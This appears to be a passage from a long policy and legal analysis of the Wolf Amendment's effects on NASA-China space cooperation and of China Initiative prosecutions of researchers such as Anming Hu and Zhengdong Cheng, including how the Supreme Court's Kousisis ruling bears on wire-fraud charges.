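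It is less clear who will do the technical work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not identify who would staff the alert channel. If OSTP provides the experts, they will need either a certification or the Justice Department to stand by its 2011 opinion. An official who relied on that opinion would be hard to convict of a wilful violation, even if a later administration withdrew it. The more realistic risk, which OSTP also ran in 2011, is a GAO finding against the office and a dispute with the subcommittees that set its budget.

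OLC's reasoning applies only to people who conduct diplomacy for the president or support that work. A university researcher on a NASA grant cannot use it to justify a joint project with a Chinese laboratory, even if the project would be useful to both governments.

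## What did the ban do to space science?

While OSTP kept meeting Chinese officials in 2011, NASA obeyed the ban and stopped its joint work with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The law plainly required some of what NASA gave up over the next few years, but officials gave up the rest because they were afraid of breaking the law.

### Geodesy, stopped and restarted

One agreement that NASA suspended covered space geodesy, the measurement of the Earth's size, shape, rotation and gravity, partly from satellites. NASA and its Chinese partners had signed it in 1997 and renewed it in 2010. NASA had little choice under the 2011 clause, because the agreement was a bilateral programme and Congress had not yet created the certification procedure.

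The work resumed in the autumn of 2013. *Wolf Usurps NASA Authority on International Cooperation* (Kulacki 2013) reported Bolden's statement that he had settled the matter by talking to Wolf before travelling to Beijing that September. Kulacki welcomed the restart but objected to how it was reached, arguing that if NASA had to ask one congressman what it could do, its officials could not work out the rules for themselves. He also accused Wolf of breaking his own law by agreeing to the restart. That accusation goes too far if NASA certified the work, as the clause by then allowed, but the clause does not let a subcommittee chairman give permission in conversation.

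The statute therefore explains why the geodesy work stopped in 2011, but not why it stayed suspended after certification became available. Kulacki does not estimate how much the pause harmed the science.

### The Kepler conference

NASA's Ames Research Center in California was due to host a conference on planets around other stars from November 4 to 8, 2013. The conference was named after Kepler, NASA's planet-hunting telescope. Ames staff told Chinese applicants by email that federal law forbade NASA to host any citizen of China at its facilities, including scientists who already worked at American institutions.

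Two prominent American astronomers, Geoff Marcy of Berkeley and Debra Fischer of Yale, said they would boycott the meeting. Marcy told the organisers that a meeting about planets trillions of miles away had "no national security implications", according to *NASA ban on Chinese scientists 'inaccurate': lawmaker* (2013).

Wolf agreed that Ames had got the law wrong. In an October 8 letter to Bolden, the head of NASA, he wrote that the clause mainly restricted bilateral activity and did not apply to individual Chinese citizens unless they represented their government (Wolf 2013, *Text of October 2013 Wolf Letter to Bolden Regarding Chinese Nationals*). Any wider exclusion was "entirely an agency policy", he wrote, referring to the freeze on new credentials that Bolden had ordered that March after the Langley arrest. Wolf understood that NASA had since lifted the freeze. If so, neither the statute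 nor agency policy barred the astronomers, and Ames staff refused them by mistake.

The mistake was understandable, because Ames staff had seen that an international meeting could get NASA into trouble. On March 4, Wolf had written to Bolden about an international meeting on Earth observation satellites that Langley was about to host and Chinese officials planned to attend (Research Professional News' *NASA remains under fire for interaction with China* (2013)). NASA Watch's *Wolf to Bolden* quotes his demand that NASA cancel their participation because it had not certified the visit in time. Wolf had a strong legal case in that instance, since the ban on hosting official visitors has no exception for multilateral meetings.

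Wolf had also attacked Ames earlier in the year for letting young Chinese engineers attend a course there in 2009. In October he wrote to correct the centre for being too strict, but in the same letter he called it "a rat's nest of inappropriate and possibly illegal activities" and complained about the number of foreigners invited to work there. Ames managers could therefore expect trouble if they admitted a Chinese visitor, but had no reason to expect it for refusing one until the boycott.

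Some of the caution that people blame on the Wolf Amendment predates it and came from US rules on technology. Kulacki (2013), in *Wolf Shirks Responsibility for Effects of China Ban*, wrote that NASA scientists had avoided Chinese colleagues even before 2011 because those rules treated many ideas about space technology as defence items. A casual conversation at a conference could therefore look like an illegal export.

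NASA invited the Chinese scientists to reapply. That November, Bolden insisted that the agency "did not reverse itself". But eight years later he conceded that "we overreacted", in a discussion transcribed in Secure World Foundation's *10 Years of the Wolf Amendment* (2021).

### The contacts that went ahead

In the same discussion, Bolden said the clause had done little to limit NASA's work with China in science and aeronautics, and that the real loss was in human spaceflight. He recalled briefing Congress before NASA worked with China on air traffic safety and before it gave China data to help choose a landing site for an early lunar lander. American and Chinese scientists also studied Himalayan glaciers together. In 2013, however, Bolden had complained that the terms were "a lot more restrictive than Congress thinks they are".

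Visas were an obstacle in addition to congressional notice, although the Wolf Amendment does not deal with them. Bolden said the State Department had been slow to issue visas, so some Chinese participants could not arrive in time even after NASA had cleared a meeting.

The best-documented certified project came in January 2019, when China's Chang'e-4 became the first spacecraft to land on the far side of the Moon. China gave NASA the planned landing time and place. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter then photographed the site, and NASA shared the images. CSIS's *Bad Idea*, a critique of the ban, explains that the two agencies agreed to publish any significant findings worldwide, so neither would be sending the other private data. That made it easier for NASA to certify that the project posed no risk of a harmful transfer.

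In The Space Review's *Defanging the Wolf Amendment*, NASA adviser Patrick Besha said that the two sides had no formal agreement and coordinated only on that one mission. Mike Gold, who chaired a government advisory committee on commercial space, said in the same article that the clause was not a prohibition, because NASA could work with China after taking two sensible steps. Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation agreed about the text but said that "the effect of it has been to prohibit it", since agencies were reluctant to ask and Congress criticised those that did.

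NASA made few certifications, which fits Weeden's account but could also mean that it had few joint projects worth proposing. Leaders' preferences mattered too. In October 2018 the head of China's space agency suggested drawing up a list of possible joint projects. The NASA administrator, Jim Bridenstine, was encouraging at first, but by February 2019 he was saying that cooperation was not a door he was "opening wide", although the law did not require him to lose interest.

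### Moon samples from Chang'e-5

In December 2020 China's Chang'e-5 mission brought back 1,731 grams of lunar rock and soil, the first since a Soviet mission in 1976. In late 2023 China invited foreign scientists to apply to borrow samples. NASA then told researchers in an internal email that it had "certified its intent to Congress" to let NASA-funded scientists apply, as Ling reported in the South China Morning Post.

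This certification covered only the first stage, and NASA and the China National Space Administration (CNSA) still had to agree on loan terms. Baptista reported for Reuters that in October 2024 Bill Nelson, then the head of NASA, said four American universities had applied and that he expected to need a second certification before any rocks could be delivered.

The two agencies never agreed on terms. Timothy Glotch, a planetary scientist at Stony Brook University, told the news site Inside Outer Space that he therefore could not use NASA money to study the samples. His university paid for the travel and analysis instead.

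In April 2025 CNSA announced that seven institutions in six countries, including Stony Brook and Brown University, would receive samples. Science (2025) reported that both American universities were paying for the research themselves and were still completing their loan agreements. CNSA had received 24 proposals. If Nelson's figure of four American proposals is right, two of those four succeeded, compared with five of about twenty others, so China does not seem to have penalized applicants for being American.

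The statute required NASA to certify any bilateral work that it paid for. It did not require the loan talks to fail, and Glotch did not say which side was responsible for their failure. But NASA could not fund the work without an agreement it could certify. For Stony Brook and Brown, the ban meant that the money had to come from somewhere other than NASA. The ban has a greater effect on universities that cannot find other funding.

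When Chang'e-6 returned with samples from the far side of the Moon in June 2024, a Chinese space official said the Wolf Amendment was the obstacle to cooperation with the United States (ABC News, *China calls on scientists of all nations to study lunar samples*). NASA administrator Bill Nelson replied that the agency would vet any American request for samples, as it had for Chang'e-5 (CNN, *NASA administrator weighs in on China's historic lunar far side samples*).

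### What nobody seems to have measured

These cases show that the ban stopped or complicated particular projects, but not how much research it prevented. Journalists wrote about the Kepler conference because famous astronomers protested, while a project that two scientists decided not to propose leaves no record.

No published study appears to compare US–China co-authorship in space and planetary science before and after 2011. The closest substitute is a publication search by the House Select Committee on China. The committee was looking for violations, and its search suited that purpose, but it covered only the previous ten years and so included no papers from before the ban. It also did not compare NASA's researchers with similar scientists whom the ban did not cover. The hundreds of apparently bilateral papers it found could mean that the ban had little effect, or they could be what remained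 after a steep fall.

A better test would follow US–China papers from well before 2011 and compare those funded by NASA with those funded by the National Science Foundation, which had no such ban. If the NASA papers fell behind the others after 2011, the clause would be a likely cause. The test would probably still understate the effect, because many astronomers hold grants from both agencies and may have avoided Chinese colleagues altogether. Researchers might also have left NASA's name off a paper to avoid questions.

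### Tiangong and the International Space Station

Critics of the ban often argue that China built Tiangong, the space station it began assembling in orbit in 2021, because the United States had kept the country out of the International Space Station (ISS). Hung raises this question in a law review article, *Did Exclusion Ignite China's Drive to Compete in Space Station Technology?*

China's exclusion from the ISS predates the Wolf Amendment. The United States had rebuffed China in the early 2000s, according to Physics Today, and a Chinese vice minister again expressed interest in joining in 2007. The Obama administration then tried to include China. Bolden said NASA wanted Chinese astronauts to do research on the station without making China a full partner, and he drafted an agreement modelled on the one with Russia. Officials worked on it through both of Obama's terms and several times thought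 they had nearly finished, but NASA never asked Congress to approve human spaceflight with China.

China was planning its own space station before the ban. In *Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025), Dan Hart, a former space executive who favours repeal, says that exclusion strengthened China's resolve to build a station. Dean Cheng, an analyst of the Chinese military who wants to keep the ban, replies that a station was the third stage of a programme that China began in 1992. Cheng's argument is stronger, because China had already built a module for its first small station when NASA Administrator Charles Bolden visited in October 2010, six months before the ban, and his hosts let him climb into it.

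The dates make it very unlikely that the ban caused Tiangong, but they do not show whether it changed the station's timing or design. China's continued progress also does not show that the ban failed, because China might have advanced faster with American help. Critics cite that progress as evidence of failure, and Todd Harrison of CSIS told a congressional advisory commission in 2019 that the ban was "not slowing China down". By the end of 2020, China had more than 400 satellites in orbit, second only to the United States.

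Nobody knows how China would have done with that help. Its engineers might have learned from NASA and moved faster. Seats on the ISS might instead have weakened the case in Beijing for funding a separate station. Or cooperation might have changed little. In 2013, the former astronaut Leroy Chiao suggested that China might accept some cooperation and still carry on with its own plans.

Cheng, who supports the ban, accepts that it did not discourage China's ambitions, but argues that it is unfair to judge the ban by that standard because no American policy could have discouraged them. That is reasonable, but supporters then have to defend the ban on other grounds, such as technology that it kept from China.

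### Technology, prestige and insight

There is some evidence that contact with Americans can help China's space programme. Kevin Pollpeter, a specialist at the research organisation CNA, said that the success rate of Chinese launches rose from about 70 percent in the 1990s to about 95 percent later. He credited reforms in Chinese industry and illegal technology transfers by American companies. But those companies were not working for NASA, and the Wolf Amendment would not have stopped them.

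In December 2024 the University of Delaware settled a civil claim that it had failed to disclose a professor's Chinese government ties on a NASA grant. The select committee then found Chinese documents that named the professor as the scientific lead on a small radar satellite. Citing this overlap, the committee questioned whether American-funded work had helped the satellite, but it did not show that the work had.

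Hart calls the ban redundant because export controls, which require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad, already cover nearly every space system. But these controls generally exempt research that scientists intend to publish, and the select committee worries most about published research. The ban therefore covers work that export controls don't. It is less clear whether this adds much protection, because anyone in China can read the papers once they appear. The committee argues that working together also passes on skills and methods that a paper leaves out.

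The ban looks less effective at protecting American prestige. It never applied to America's allies, and Bolden said that NASA encouraged its ISS partners to work with China as much as they could. The Italian astronaut Samantha Cristoforetti trained with the Chinese, hoping to fly to their station. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Final Frontier* (2025) describes how China has used its space programme to deepen its relations with developing countries. China could also look generous with little sacrifice by lending Chang'e-5 samples to Americans while Chinese scientists still had no access to NASA's lunar samples. In this case the United States restricted access, although the select committee says that China takes from open science without giving access in return.

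*Tame the wolf, release the panda*, an argument for repeal in The Space Review, goes further and predicts that treating China as an equal in space would satisfy its desire for status and make it behave better. This is a guess about Chinese leaders' motives, and Cheng doubts it because Chinese ships and aircraft have continued to operate dangerously despite agreements with the United States on avoiding incidents.

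Critics of the ban say that cooperation would also teach Americans how a secretive programme works. Bolden's 2010 trip supports them, as his team spent about a week in China and saw the launch site for its human missions. Cheng objects that China deliberately hides even its space budget, and that its military runs much of the programme, so NASA would in effect be cooperating with the military. Yet the Pentagon already talks to the Chinese military. In 1999 Congress restricted those contacts in 12 sensitive areas, including military space operations, but visits and high-level meetings continued. Cheng cites the 1999 limits as a precedent for the Wolf Amendment, whereas Pollpeter suggested them as a possible model for replacing it. A list of forbidden subjects would let NASA discuss everything else without certifying each meeting.

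Cooperation could matter most in an emergency. Bolden had hoped that China would adopt a docking system compatible with the ISS, in case one country had to rescue the other's crew. The Space Review noted that China's Shenzhou and the American Dragon capsule still use different docking mechanisms, and that fixing this would probably require NASA to deal directly with its Chinese counterpart.

### Repeal or stricter enforcement

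Even Hart does not want Congress to repeal the clause at once. He thinks China would see this as a concession, and he would rather the two governments first agree on modest projects such as rescue in orbit or exchanging scientific data. Cheng wants China's behaviour to change first. He argues that space cooperation follows better relations rather than creating them, and points out that the ISS partnership with Russia came only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Hart cites the joint Apollo–Soyuz flight of 1975 as a counterexample, but it took place during a thaw in the Cold War, so it fits Cheng's view at least as well.

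In 2026 Congress moved towards stricter enforcement. In February Grassley and Moolenaar (2026), who chair the Senate Judiciary Committee and the House Select Committee on China, asked the FBI how many exceptions NASA had sought since fiscal 2015 and how the bureau assessed them. In his foreword to the select committee's May report, Wolf called for criminal, civil and administrative penalties for violations.

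NASA had by then set up a research security office, which the committee praised as a model for other agencies. NASA told R&D World, a trade publication, that it had not changed its interpretation of the clause, but its grantees still had new questions to answer. In its *NASA Compliance Updates*, Northwestern University advises researchers whose Chinese affiliations have ended to notify the contracting officer "so that funding may continue".

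## How did undisclosed Chinese ties become federal crimes?

The Wolf Amendment carries no criminal penalty, and no general federal law made it a crime for an American professor to hold a second post in China. Under the China Initiative, prosecutors instead charged researchers with leaving their Chinese ties off their paperwork. They relied mainly on decades-old laws against wire fraud and false statements, which apply to almost any business with the government.

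### From a blank on a form to an indictment

Federal research grants normally go to a university, not to the professor who does the work. Before applying, the university has the professor list outside jobs and other funding. It then makes promises to the agency based on those answers, often in a document the professor never signs. If the professor leaves out a paid post in Beijing, the promise may be false even though the administrator who signed it believed it.

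The professor can still be guilty, because under section 2 of the federal criminal code, someone who deliberately causes another person to commit a prohibited act is liable as if he or she had done it. Prosecutors therefore charged professors with causing their universities to mislead the agency. They tied each count to a particular message, such as an emailed contract or a request for payment. In the best-known case, against Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, they based one count of wire fraud on a $5,000 invoice. Wire fraud has a maximum sentence of 20 years.

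Neither charge requires proof that the researcher gave China anything. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which covers the crime the China Initiative was set up to fight, is very different.

| Crime | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud | A scheme to obtain money or property by a deception that matters to the victim; intent to defraud; use of interstate wires, such as email | 20 years |
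| False statement | A false statement on a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction; the falsehood was material; the person made it, or caused it, knowingly and wilfully | 5 years |
| Economic espionage | Knowingly stealing, copying or receiving a trade secret, with the intent or knowledge that this will benefit a foreign government or its agents | 15 years |

Under the 1996 act, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. University research that scientists intend to publish rarely meets that definition. The same definition applies to a separate section of the act, which punishes trade secret theft for anyone's commercial benefit with up to 10 years in prison.

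A disclosure case can depend on whether a falsehood was material, meaning that it could influence the decision of the person who received it. An appeals court reversed the false-statement conviction of Feng Tao, a Kansas professor, because the agencies had made their funding decisions before he submitted the form in question (Salina Post, 2024).

The Justice Department held that concealing a Chinese post from a funder was itself fraud, even if no theft or espionage had taken place. *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative* (Thomas, 2021) describes this theory and its critics' objections. The theory let prosecutors bring a case when they suspected espionage but could not prove it, which is how Hu's case began.

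### Why joining a talent programme was usually lawful

Many of the disclosure cases involved talent programmes, which China's national and local governments use to recruit scientists from abroad, including Chinese scientists who have settled there. The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008. Recruits could receive a salary and research money for working in China, either full-time or for a few months a year.

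In an affidavit for *United States of America v. Zhengdong Cheng*, a case discussed below, an FBI agent said that the programmes gave scientists a large financial incentive to transfer technology to China, "licitly or otherwise" (Harper, 2020). As "licitly" implies, some of what recruits did was legal. No general American law barred a professor from teaching a paid course in Shenzhen or doing publishable research there. But it was illegal to hand over trade secrets, to send controlled technology abroad without a licence, or to lie to a federal agency about the job.

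Federal employees had less freedom than university staff. Meyya Meyyappan, a senior NASA scientist, broke the terms of his employment by failing to disclose that he had joined a programme, according to the US Department of Justice's *Senior NASA Scientist Pleads Guilty*. But the crime he admitted was making false statements to investigators and prosecutors. The rules for university researchers have since become stricter. A 2022 law required funding agencies to exclude members of programmes it classes as malign from the research they fund.

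### The investigation of Anming Hu

Hu, a nanotechnology researcher, joined the University of Tennessee in Knoxville in November 2013. He was also a professor at the Beijing University of Technology. *United States of America v. Anming Hu* (2021), the judge's opinion from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, describes a Beijing contract for 2016 to 2018. The contract required at least two months' work a year and paid about $4,700 a month, depending on how much he worked.

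The FBI at first suspected Anming Hu of economic espionage. The lead agent, Kujtim Sadiku, had information that Hu belonged to the Thousand Talents Plan. Hu denied it in an interview in April 2018, and Sadiku believed him. But Hu also mentioned his NASA grants, and Sadiku had to look up how they worked. Sadiku continued to investigate Hu until at least late 2019, though the suspicion of espionage proved unfounded. The FBI had also tried to recruit Hu. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021) reported that the FBI admitted keeping him under surveillance for two years after he refused to spy for the United States.

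The remaining evidence was Hu's paperwork. On six university forms between 2013 and 2019, he had answered "no" when asked whether he worked for another organisation, and he had left the Beijing job off his tenure application. But his annual reports to Tennessee mentioned a visiting student from the Beijing university and listed papers that named both universities as his employers. NASA's investigator, Lee Gibson, had not read these reports, and Sadiku had not read all of them.

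It was also unclear whether the forms required Hu to disclose the job. Tennessee's conflict-of-interest policy gave payments of more than $10,000 as an example of what staff had to report. Hu's lawyer used this threshold, according to *Professor acquittal is China Initiative out of control*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Two months' pay at the Beijing rate came to about $9,400. The university's provost testified that the policy's examples were not exhaustive, but accepted that a summer job paying less than $10,000 would not be a conflict.

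In February 2020 a grand jury indicted Hu on three counts of wire fraud and three of causing false statements. The charges concerned two NASA-funded projects: a $60,000 subcontract from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and a $50,000 agreement with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Prosecutors said that Hu had concealed his Beijing post from the University of Tennessee, causing it to certify falsely that it was complying with the Wolf Amendment.

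### The university's ambiguous assurance

To convict Hu, the jury had to find that he knew NASA's restriction covered his job. NASA's guidance applied the restriction to Chinese universities, but prosecutors could not show that Hu had ever seen it. His two NASA contracts defined the restriction in terms of China and Chinese-owned companies, without mentioning Chinese universities, and required the University of Tennessee, not Hu, to comply.

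The university's own explanation made the rule harder to understand. In January 2016, while Hu was preparing an earlier proposal to JPL, university administrator Drew Haswell told him the proposal would need a "China Assurance". Hu thought this referred to a laboratory in Hefei whose X-ray equipment he hoped to use. He sent Haswell a letter from a professor there describing the professor's long collaboration with him, and asked whether it solved the problem. Haswell replied that NASA wanted a promise to comply with its restriction, but that the university understood the restriction not to apply to faculty, staff and students.

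Tennessee had added an exemption to its standard assurance for "students, faculty and staff from non-Chinese entities" who did fundamental research, meaning research intended for open publication. The university may have meant to protect Chinese citizens who worked only for Tennessee, which would have matched NASA's policy. But Hu was on the faculty of an American university, so he could also read the exemption as covering him, whatever other job he had.

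Yoseph Bar-Cohen, the JPL scientist who was writing the proposal with Hu, warned him more plainly. Hu had sent him a letter from a colleague at the Beijing university offering the use of equipment. Bar-Cohen removed the reference to the Chinese facility because, he wrote, NASA did not allow "such formal collaboration". He then told Hu that the proposal could not include any collaboration with institutes in China.

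The university did not explain the rule clearly until March 2019, when it told staff at a training session that Chinese citizens could usually work on NASA projects if they had no current affiliation with a Chinese company or university. By then Hu had submitted all his NASA proposals.

### The mistrial and the acquittal

Hu was the first professor charged under the China Initiative to go to trial. In June 2021 the jurors deliberated over three days and could not agree, so Judge Thomas Varlan declared a mistrial. Prosecutors announced on July 30 that they would try Hu again. On September 9 Varlan prevented a second trial by acquitting him on all six counts. A judge may do this only if no rational jury could convict, even when the judge draws every reasonable inference in the prosecution's favour.

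Hu's lawyers argued that the NASA restriction was too vague to support any of the charges. Varlan rejected this argument because neither crime required proof that NASA had violated the restriction. He acquitted Hu of wire fraud for two other reasons.

Varlan's first reason was that Hu had not intended to harm NASA. For this he relied on *Takhalov*, a 2016 appeals court ruling that distinguished deceiving people from defrauding them. In an example from that ruling, a man gets his neighbour to hurry over by pretending his child is ill, then asks her for four quarters in exchange for a dollar. He has deceived her, but he has defrauded her only if the dollar is counterfeit. Varlan thought NASA was like a neighbour who had received a real dollar. Gibson had testified that NASA "got their research" and was satisfied with it, and that Hu "did not steal money from NASA".

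Prosecutors replied that NASA had bargained for research by someone whose involvement would not make NASA break the law. Varlan did not accept this, citing a 1997 decision by his own appeals court, *Frost*, which had thrown out fraud convictions over a NASA chemist's failure to disclose ties to a research firm. In that case, as in Hu's, NASA would not have paid less or received more if it had known the truth.

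Varlan's second reason was that prosecutors had not proved that Hu understood the rule. He called Bar-Cohen's emails perhaps the prosecution's strongest evidence. A jury could infer from them that Hu knew he must not work with a Chinese university on a NASA project, but there was no evidence that he had. The jury could not infer that he knew his professorship in Beijing barred him from NASA projects altogether. It was also unlikely that Hu was trying to hide his ties to China from NASA, because he first denied having another job more than two years before he applied for NASA money, in 2013, and he had volunteered letters about his Chinese collaborations.

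Varlan acquitted Hu on the three false-statement counts for the second reason alone. If Hu did not know that his Beijing job broke the rule, he did not know that the university's certifications were false.

The second reason is stronger, although a prosecutor could object to how Varlan weighed the evidence. Investigators had found a 2016 résumé on Hu's computer that listed the Beijing post, but the résumé in his university hiring file omitted it. Varlan mentioned both documents but did not discuss them in his reasons. The difference between them makes it more likely that Hu hid the job from Tennessee, but he could have done that for reasons unrelated to NASA. Gibson himself assumed that Hu had been thinking of tenure.

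No higher court reviewed the decision, because the constitutional ban on double jeopardy, or trying a person twice for the same crime, also prevents the government from appealing this kind of acquittal.

### Zhengdong Cheng's guilty plea

Zhengdong Cheng, a chemical engineer at Texas A&M University, worked on a $746,967 NASA grant for experiments on the International Space Station. Agents arrested him in August 2020 on charges of wire fraud, false statements and conspiracy. In the US Department of Justice's announcement, *NASA Researcher Arrested for False Statements and Wire Fraud*, John Demers, who ran the China Initiative, spoke of the consequences of "undisclosed participation" in a talent programme. *Legal Docket by CourtListener*, a page on the case by the advocacy group APA Justice, points out that prosecutors did not charge economic espionage or trade secret theft, as was also true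 in Hu's case.

According to Harper, Cheng had much more to disclose than Hu. He directed a research institute at Guangdong University of Technology, had co-founded a company linked to it, and had spent part of 2017 and 2018 as a paid visiting professor in Shenzhen. He had joined two talent programmes and applied to Thousand Talents. He approved Texas A&M's 2013 proposal to NASA, which mentioned no Chinese ties.

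The government also had better evidence that Cheng knew the rule. In August 2013 he emailed a NASA employee to ask whether he could hire Chinese students for the project, since the agency was "watching the CHINA involvement". The email proves little by itself, and raising the subject with NASA suggests he was not trying to avoid it. More significantly, in 2015 he confirmed to university officials that he had read NASA's China restriction and would not share the project's technology with anyone from a Chinese institution without an export licence. Harper says the text Cheng had read covered Chinese universities by name. Prosecutors had no comparable evidence that Hu knew the rule.

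They could also connect Cheng's NASA grant to his work in China. Two of his papers credited both the grant and China's national science foundation, and a 2015 presentation about his Chinese company listed the grant first among his research projects. In Hu's case, Gibson had found no evidence that anyone in China worked on the NASA projects.

In January 2022 Andrew Hanen, a judge in Houston, refused to dismiss the charges on the basis of the restriction's exact terms, according to Law360's *USA v. Cheng*. No jury heard the evidence, because Cheng pleaded guilty that September to two new charges, violating NASA regulations and falsifying official documents (Lozano, *Professor, NASA researcher pleads guilty in China ties case*, Associated Press). Under the plea agreement, these replaced the original charges, which included wire fraud.

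The Texas A&M University System's *Texas professor pleads guilty for hiding connections with China* summarises the plea agreement, which required Cheng to pay a $20,000 fine and return $86,876 to NASA. Harper said Cheng had personally received that amount from the grant. Cheng admitted that he had intentionally submitted materially false information. He was sentenced to the roughly 13 months he had already spent in jail before the plea.

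The main difference between the two cases is the evidence that Cheng knew the rule, but this does not fully explain why he was convicted and the other man acquitted. Cheng's guilty plea spared him further time in prison, while a wire fraud conviction could have brought up to 20 years. The plea confirms that he hid his Chinese ties, but it does not establish that hiding them was wire fraud. Varlan's opinion remained the fuller analysis of that question until the Supreme Court took up a case involving bridge painting.

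### What the Supreme Court decided in Kousisis

Stamatios Kousisis managed projects for a painting company that won work on a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. Pennsylvania's transport department required the contractors to give some of the work to a disadvantaged business, typically a small firm owned by women or minorities. Kousisis promised to buy about $6.4 million of paint supplies from such a firm. The paint came from other suppliers. The firm only passed along invoices and cheques, for which it received about $170,000. The painting was satisfactory, and Kousisis's company made a gross profit of more than $20 million.

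A jury convicted Kousisis of wire fraud. He appealed, arguing that the state had received painting work worth what it paid, so he had not tried to cause it any loss. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about whether this was a defence. In *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025), all nine Supreme Court justices rejected it as a defence.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, began with the wording of the statute, which covers schemes to "obtain" money by false pretences and does not mention loss. A collector who pays full price for a sculpture has still obtained it. Kousisis argued that the word "fraud" had always implied a financial loss, but Barrett found no such settled rule in older law. Courts required a loss when a victim sued for damages, but generally not when a victim wanted to cancel a contract or when the state prosecuted someone for obtaining property by false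 pretences. In 1840, for example, Maine's highest court upheld a conviction for selling a horse under another horse's name, although the seller claimed it was just as good.

The main limit on this kind of fraud charge is now materiality. The parties proposed two tests for it. Under the looser one, a lie is material if a reasonable person would think it important in deciding whether to make the deal. Under the stricter one, which the government proposed, the lie has to go to the essence of the bargain. Kousisis had not disputed that his lies were material, so the court did not choose between the tests.

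The justices disagreed about people who lie to get a job and then do what they promised. In a footnote, the majority wrote that a victim is injured once a material lie induces it to hand over money. Justice Neil Gorsuch gave the example of a babysitter who hides an old burglary conviction and then looks after the children well. He feared that the footnote would make her a federal criminal, and said later courts need not follow it because the case did not depend on it. Barrett answered that the footnote was essential to the decision. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have left such cases undecided.

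### Would a judge acquit Hu the same way today?

Varlan could no longer rely on his first reason as he wrote it. The Supreme Court cited *Takhalov* as an example of the position it rejected. Varlan's comparison with *Frost* was that NASA would not have saved money or received more research if it had known the truth. That argument is about financial loss, which the government no longer has to show. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains that victims of this kind of fraud are injured because they spent money in reliance on lies. Hu's prosecutors had described the harm to NASA in much the same way.

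A defence lawyer could still argue that NASA received exactly the research it was promised, and that the lie was about something else. Gorsuch and Sotomayor left this argument open, but the other seven justices joined the opinion containing the footnote, so a trial judge would probably follow it. Even under Gorsuch's approach, Kousisis was guilty because the state had paid for work that involved a disadvantaged business and did not get it. Prosecutors could likewise say that NASA paid for research that complied with the Wolf Amendment and did not get it.

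The dispute over fraud would therefore probably shift to materiality. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *Supreme Court rejects injury requirement for mail and wire fraud* describes the law on materiality as still "deeply unsettled", and each side could draw on the separate opinions in *Kousisis*. Sotomayor thought the disadvantaged-business rule material partly because the state's federal funding depended on it. The Wolf Amendment is at least as important to NASA, which cannot legally spend money in breach of it. But Justice Clarence Thomas doubted that a condition unrelated to the quality of the work could be essential to the bargain, and nobody suggested that Hu's Beijing job made his research worse.

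Thomas also noted that if the government keeps paying after it learns of a violation, that is strong evidence the rule was not material. In 2018 a Tennessee administrator who had heard about possible problems with Hu had the university's lawyers ask whether federal agents thought she should sign the Marshall agreement. She was told to go ahead, and NASA funded the work. Two of the three wire fraud counts concerned that agreement. Prosecutors could answer that the agents did not want to reveal an unfinished investigation. They could also point to Bar-Cohen's testimony that he would have stopped working with Hu had he known about the Beijing job.

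*Kousisis* does not affect Varlan's second reason. Barrett described the crime as "intentionally lying" to get someone into a deal, so prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant knew the truth and meant to deceive. False-statement charges never required a financial loss, and Varlan had dismissed those solely for lack of proof that Hu acted knowingly. On the same evidence, he would probably acquit Hu again on all six counts, but only because prosecutors had not proved that Hu understood the rule.

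Cooley's *US Supreme Court Upholds Wire Fraud Convictions, Says Economic Loss Not Required* (2025) presents the decision as no radical change in the court's approach to fraud. For researchers with undisclosed Chinese posts, though, it removes a defence that had worked at trial. Hu could also claim that nobody had explained the rule, but that defence is harder to use than it was in 2016. Universities such as George Mason now ask applicants for NASA money directly about their Chinese ties, and a professor who falsely answers "no" will struggle to make the same claim.

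## How did the prosecutions end, and did the risk end with them?

Prosecutors won convictions against most of the researchers they accused of hiding Chinese ties, usually through guilty pleas to making a false statement or to a tax offence. The more serious accusation, that researchers had defrauded the agencies that funded them, failed in the best-known cases. After the Justice Department dropped the China Initiative's name in 2022, it relied more on civil claims against universities and other research institutions. More recently, federal agents have searched and arrested Chinese researchers at the border.

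### How many cases were there?

The Justice Department never defined what made a case part of the China Initiative or published an official total. It kept a web page of examples, which listed 71 prosecutions in June 2021. That November it removed at least 20 cases and added about four, according to APA Justice's *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*. At least seven of the deleted cases had ended in dismissal or acquittal, so the new page made the programme look more successful than it was.

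The fullest count, a database published in December 2021 by the university-owned magazine MIT Technology Review, lists 77 cases and about 150 defendants, nearly 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage. Nineteen cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and 23 concerned research integrity, mostly undisclosed ties to China. Courts had convicted only about a quarter of the defendants, partly because many of the others, such as hackers and intelligence officers, were in China and may never appear before an American judge.

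The best list covering only scientists comes from APA Justice, a critic of the programme, and was last updated in 2022. It names 25 people, including a few who worked for the government or for hospitals. The table sorts them by main accusation and adds later outcomes for three.

| Main accusation | People | Cleared | Convicted of something | No outcome listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding Chinese ties, income or funding | 15 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
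| Visa fraud, mostly over hidden military ties | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Stealing trade secrets | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Smuggling biological samples | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Of the ten people convicted in the first row, eight pleaded guilty. Prosecutors had charged several with wire fraud, but none ended up with a conviction for it. Most had lied to an agency or an investigator, or had left Chinese income off a tax return. Song Guo Zheng of Ohio State University received the heaviest sentence, 37 months in prison and an order to repay $3.4 million to the National Institutes of Health. Xiao-Jiang Li of Emory University received a year's probation.

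None of the 15 was charged with economic espionage. In a report after the programme's first two years, the government conceded that prosecutors had won convictions in only three cases involving academics, none for economic espionage, according to ASBMB, the American biochemists' society.

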